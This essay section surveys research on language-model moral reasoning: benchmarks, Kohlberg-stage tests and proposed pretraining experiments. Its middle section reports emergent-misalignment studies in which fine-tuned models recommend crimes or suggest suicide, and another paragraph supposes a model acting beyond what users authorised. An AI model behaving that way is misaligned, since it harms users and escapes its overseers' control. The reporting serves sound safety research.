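In the second stage, people or other programs rate the model's answers, and engineers adjust the model to give more answers like those rated highly. This feedback could make the model favour some moral views over others, or just teach it to express them better. *MoralReason* (2025) describes a way to train models with rewards to use utilitarian, deontological (duty-based) or virtue-based reasoning. Since the same method can teach rival theories, the fact that a model accepts one of them after such training is no evidence that the theory is true.

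### How well models reason about moral problems

Most tests require models to give verdicts, which a model can get right just by having learned what people usually condemn. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and about half also required reasons.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and some members of the public on 12 moral problems from earlier research. Each had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of these tasks, and several did better.

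The researchers then wrote 12 new problems that avoided morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant facts. Judges would have preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice of features to the human one about 53 per cent of the time on the published problems, but only about 41 per cent on the new ones. The differences are modest, and the researchers had chosen the best of several human answers to each problem. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

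Newer models seem harder to distract. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old conversation, and measured how similar the new lists were to the originals. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 means that the lists match. Lists about unrelated cases scored about 0.61, so the models were not just giving the same vague list every time. The test measured how stable the lists were but did not check whether they were correct.

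The most detailed test of reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how well someone reasons about 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked for you. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and another language model decides whether the reasoning meets it. The 14 models tested met 72 to 86 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 27 to 65 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically.

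Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that this compares different tasks, because the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays. They asked models to write criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered. Some of their results, from 100 dilemmas, were:

| Model | Score for its essay | Share of the philosophers' criteria in its list |
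|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (small) | 53.5 | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B (small) | 54.4 | 81.2% |

The small models could list nearly as many relevant considerations as the large ones, but used fewer of them when writing an essay. Zhu and Lazar think that models acquire most of the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and that later training affects how well they select and organise it.

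They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke *MoReBench*'s rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After they had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria, the average essay score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This suggests the original test was too strict, but the new one may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on it, and GPT-5.4, which had helped to rewrite it, scored 89.9.

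Models do even better on Kohlberg's scale. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, and had other models assign the answers to stages. The scoring models placed 86 per cent of the answers at Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20 per cent for human adults, and even the smallest model averaged above Stage 5. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", because they think the models learned to sound like mature reasoners without developing as people do.

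Kasat and colleagues' evidence for this is mixed. A language model learns from moral philosophy without first having a child's experience of conflict, so there is no reason to expect it to go through Kohlberg's stages in the order children do. Kasat and colleagues also consider it suspicious that each model reasons at much the same stage in every dilemma, but someone with firm principles might do that too. They found that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed to belong to Stage 3 or 4. This isn't a real inconsistency, because Kohlberg's scheme assigns stages to reasons and not to choices. The high scores are more useful as a warning that the scale may not distinguish accepting a stage's reasoning from imitating it. Emler's conservative students could imitate a higher stage without accepting it, and language models have had far more training in imitation.

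### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

*MoReBench* found that models' scores on its moral reasoning test were at most weakly correlated with their results on AIME 25 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) and Chatbot Arena (users' preferences). All the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.22. Larger models didn't reliably beat smaller ones from the same company either. If general intelligence were enough for moral reasoning, we might expect models that are better at mathematics and coding to do better on moral tests too.

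This is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems. With only 14 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. It also scored the thinking that models wrote before they answered, and for some companies' models only a summary of that thinking was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro, known for its success in mathematics competitions, had the lowest score for logical reasoning. But when Zhu and Lazar scored the final answers of 13 models by the original criteria, it came first.

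Even a reliable result would be hard to interpret. The models might lack some extra structure that moral reasoning requires, or the test might mostly measure familiarity with what moral philosophers usually mention. The success of Gemma 3 4B suggests the second explanation, since a small model can learn a list of common considerations without being able to solve hard problems. To test whether better reasoning improves moral judgement, researchers would need moral problems that a model can't solve by recalling what people have written about similar ones.

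### What happens when a model learns to write bad code

A model's behaviour can also change without any new training in ethics. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which usually gives harmless answers, by training it further on 6,000 programming requests answered with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to many questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

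*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded wrong answers without showing the model any examples.

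Training a model to ignore "check the brakes" can also make it ignore "don't rob banks", which suggests that it doesn't store the two as unrelated facts. To find out what connected them, Wang and colleagues used a second network to divide GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each active for a particular kind of text. They found ten features with an especially strong effect on misalignment, including one they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A "bad boy persona" also appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models trained this way.

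These features may represent kinds of people rather than wrongness itself. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in other models, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. A model trained on thousands of such stories may predict that someone who knowingly gives dangerous advice about brakes would also recommend robbing a bank. If so, it has learned how people imagine villains, which is useful for predicting stories but is not an independent discovery about what is wrong.

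*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by wearing away the good behaviour that earlier training produced. However, Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Erosion of safety training can't explain that result, though it may add to the misalignment in other models.

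Misaligned models seem to keep a good deal of knowledge about harm. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three versions of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They scored the models' harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the worst of ten answers to each question, and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. After fine-tuning, the average harmfulness score rose from 0.07 to 0.71, and the models' self-ratings rose from close to 0 to a fairly accurate 0.62.

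This resembles the neighbour at the bear-baiting who can explain why it is wrong and goes anyway, but there are two reasons for caution. A model playing a villain might call itself evil because villains in stories do, although it would still need some grasp of what "evil" means. The models' self-ratings also became less accurate after the researchers retrained them on correct answers, with self-rated harmfulness falling to 0.14 while average harmfulness fell only to 0.43. A better test would ask the same model, before and after fine-tuning, whether other people's acts are wrong. If its judgements stayed the same while its own advice became much worse, that would be strong evidence that a model can keep moral knowledge without acting on it.

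The effect may be less stable than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes a similarly rapid recovery largely to differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers removed those differences, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that some tests don't distinguish malice from a loss of ability. It is therefore too early to conclude that models have a single switch between good and evil.

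Models that nobody has deliberately trained to misbehave may also know what is right without doing it. Snoswell and colleagues argue that current models understand morality much better than they behave. A model might, for example, solve very hard mathematical problems but often do things its users haven't authorised. This would show that ability doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but not that the model knew it was doing wrong, because it might have misunderstood the limits rather than ignored them.

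### Moral opinion and moral truth

When a language model writes that slavery is wrong and explains why, it may have worked this out or it may have learned it from the many people who wrote the same thing. Its training text contains sermons, court judgments, novels, philosophy lectures and arguments between strangers. If general learning from this text produces good moral judgement, that shows a learner with no moral module can acquire human moral opinion, but not that it could have discovered moral truth for itself.

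The tests described above can't distinguish the two, because their standards also come from people. If nearly every philosopher now rejects some moral truth, as most people in sixteenth-century London would have rejected the claim that bear-baiting is wrong, a model that discovered that truth would probably lose marks on *MoReBench*. Kilov and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

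Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that current models don't engage in moral reasoning, because a moral reasoner must work out which principles it should follow, whereas these models only predict the next word of a moral sentence. But a model also produces a mathematical proof one word at a time, and the proof can still be valid, so how a model generates its answers doesn't settle whether it has found a good argument.

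Lu also compares two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on human-written rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo and its successors learned partly or wholly by playing Go against themselves, and professional players now study moves that these programs discovered. He suggests that an AI might similarly develop an ethics of its own. However, the rules of Go determine who has won each game, so a program can learn from its mistakes without human opinions. Two copies of a model could debate ethics a million times, but they would have no comparable way to determine which copy was right.

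Researchers can still try to separate learned opinion from discovery by changing what a model learns from. Three kinds of experiment would help, though none would be decisive.

### Comparing models before and after feedback

Researchers could give a model unfamiliar moral problems after pretraining and again after training on human feedback. If it reasoned equally well both times, predicting text would be enough for it to learn moral judgement. If it reasoned well only after feedback, approval and disapproval might teach it something that prediction doesn't, as scolding might teach a child.

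Either result would concern how the model learned human morality, so it wouldn't show whether the model could discover anything new. A more informative version would reward the model only for correct mathematics and working code. If its moral views then became more consistent and moved away from the majority opinion in its training text, better general reasoning would plausibly explain the change. That result would favour the view that general intelligence is enough, especially if several models moved towards the same conclusions.

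The main difficulty is that a newly pretrained model continues text instead of answering questions. If asked whether lying is wrong, it may respond with another exam question, which shows little about what it has learned. Recent web pages also contain answers written by chatbots, so a model may pick up the effects of the feedback used to train those chatbots during its own pretraining. If it moved towards a minority view, it might have found that view in its training text.

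Existing studies only partly isolate the effect of pretraining. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Only 7 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned, and these were limited to a few kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable person. Safety training was therefore not the only source of its acceptable answers, but the model had still received other feedback. Kasat and colleagues compared models with different kinds of training after pretraining and found no significant effect on Kohlberg stage, but this comparison doesn't isolate pretraining either.

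### Training only on text from before a moral change

Another experiment would train a model only on text from before a moral change and then ask it to think carefully about the practice in question. For example, a model could be trained on text written before 1750, most of which would have defended slavery or taken it for granted, and then asked about slavery. If it concluded that slavery was wrong and gave good reasons, this would be some evidence that general reasoning can go beyond the opinions it starts from. If it defended slavery even though it reasoned well about other subjects, that would favour the view that moral discovery takes more than general reasoning.

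One answer about slavery would not be enough, since a model might disagree with its sources at random. Researchers could ask it 20 questions on which most people later changed their minds and 20 on which they didn't. Suppose it disagreed with its sources on eight of the first 20 questions and one of the second 20. If it were equally likely to disagree on any question, a gap that large in that direction would occur only about once in 100 trials. But someone who thinks moral change is only a change of fashion will not accept this method, because it treats later opinion as a guide to the truth.

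Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned against slavery in 1688, so a model trained on text up to 1750 might repeat their argument instead of discovering its own. An earlier cutoff date would remove more antislavery arguments, but it would also leave less text and probably produce a less capable model. If that model defended slavery, it might just be bad at reasoning. Engineers could also introduce modern views by accident when they trained the model to answer questions.

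Researchers have already built models from old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on writing up to that year, nearly 98 per cent of it from Harvard Library's collections. Its developers found that a fault in the document records had let in some later material. The 1913 cutoff is also too late for a test about slavery, because Britain and the United States had already abolished it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese writing up to 1840, intended for research on historical language and on what such models know about later events. Its developers used a modern language model to date the books, so dating errors could also let in later text.

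The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on text from before 1918, reproduced some of the period's prejudices. When researchers gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller one produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one invented population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. The stereotype shows that a model can absorb a period's opinions along with its language. It is weak evidence that a model can't go beyond those opinions, because these models were very small and the researchers asked them to continue a text, not to consider whether it was fair.

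A much larger model, talkie-1930-13b, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) gave it 12 moral questions that made sense both in 1930 and today, then asked people to predict whether it would call each situation good, bad or neither, and why. This tested how well people understood the model's point of view. To test whether the model could discover objective morality, researchers would have to give it arguments and time to reflect, then see whether it rejected any moral views common in its sources.

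### Filtering out moral language

In the third experiment, researchers would remove moral language from the training text. The text would still cover anatomy, animal behaviour, trade and engineering, but it would not describe anything as cruel, unfair or forbidden. Researchers would then describe a man tormenting a dog and ask the model whether there is any reason for him to stop. This is close to Campolo's proposed test of an artificial scientist.

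If the model answered that the dog's pain is a reason to stop, even though the man enjoys causing it and will never suffer for it, this would be impressive evidence that general intelligence can reach a moral conclusion. If it predicted the injuries and the man's behaviour accurately but did not give the dog's pain as a reason to stop, that would fit both the view that discovering objective morality requires extra structure and the view that there is no objective morality to discover.

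Removing words such as "wrong" and "ought" from the training text would be easy, but morality also affects how people describe facts. Kilov and colleagues point out that verbs such as "steal" and "lie" signal that something is morally at stake. Even without those words, a reader can learn from a story in which a boy hits his sister, she cries and he apologises which of them behaved badly. A filter that removed all such stories would also remove much of what the model needs to understand people. If the model then failed to object to someone's cruelty, the reason might be that it didn't understand what pain is or what the person was doing.

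The researchers would also have to ask their question in words the model understood. If they taught it the word "wrong" using examples, they would be giving it their own moral judgements. If they asked only what reasons the man had to stop, it might answer that the dog could bite him. They could rule out that answer by describing a dog tied up and muzzled, but each correction might hint at the answer they wanted.

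None of the studies described above removed moral language from pretraining. *Time Machine Experiments* kept explicit moral words out of its questions, but the model's training text contained millions of them. The work of Vetter and colleagues suggests a more manageable first step, which is to remove stories about villains, pretrain a new model on the remaining text and then fine-tune it on insecure code. If the model wrote insecure code but didn't recommend crimes, the link between the two probably came from those stories. If it did both, it might have learned the link from other human writing, or formed a more general idea of harm that didn't depend on fictional villains.
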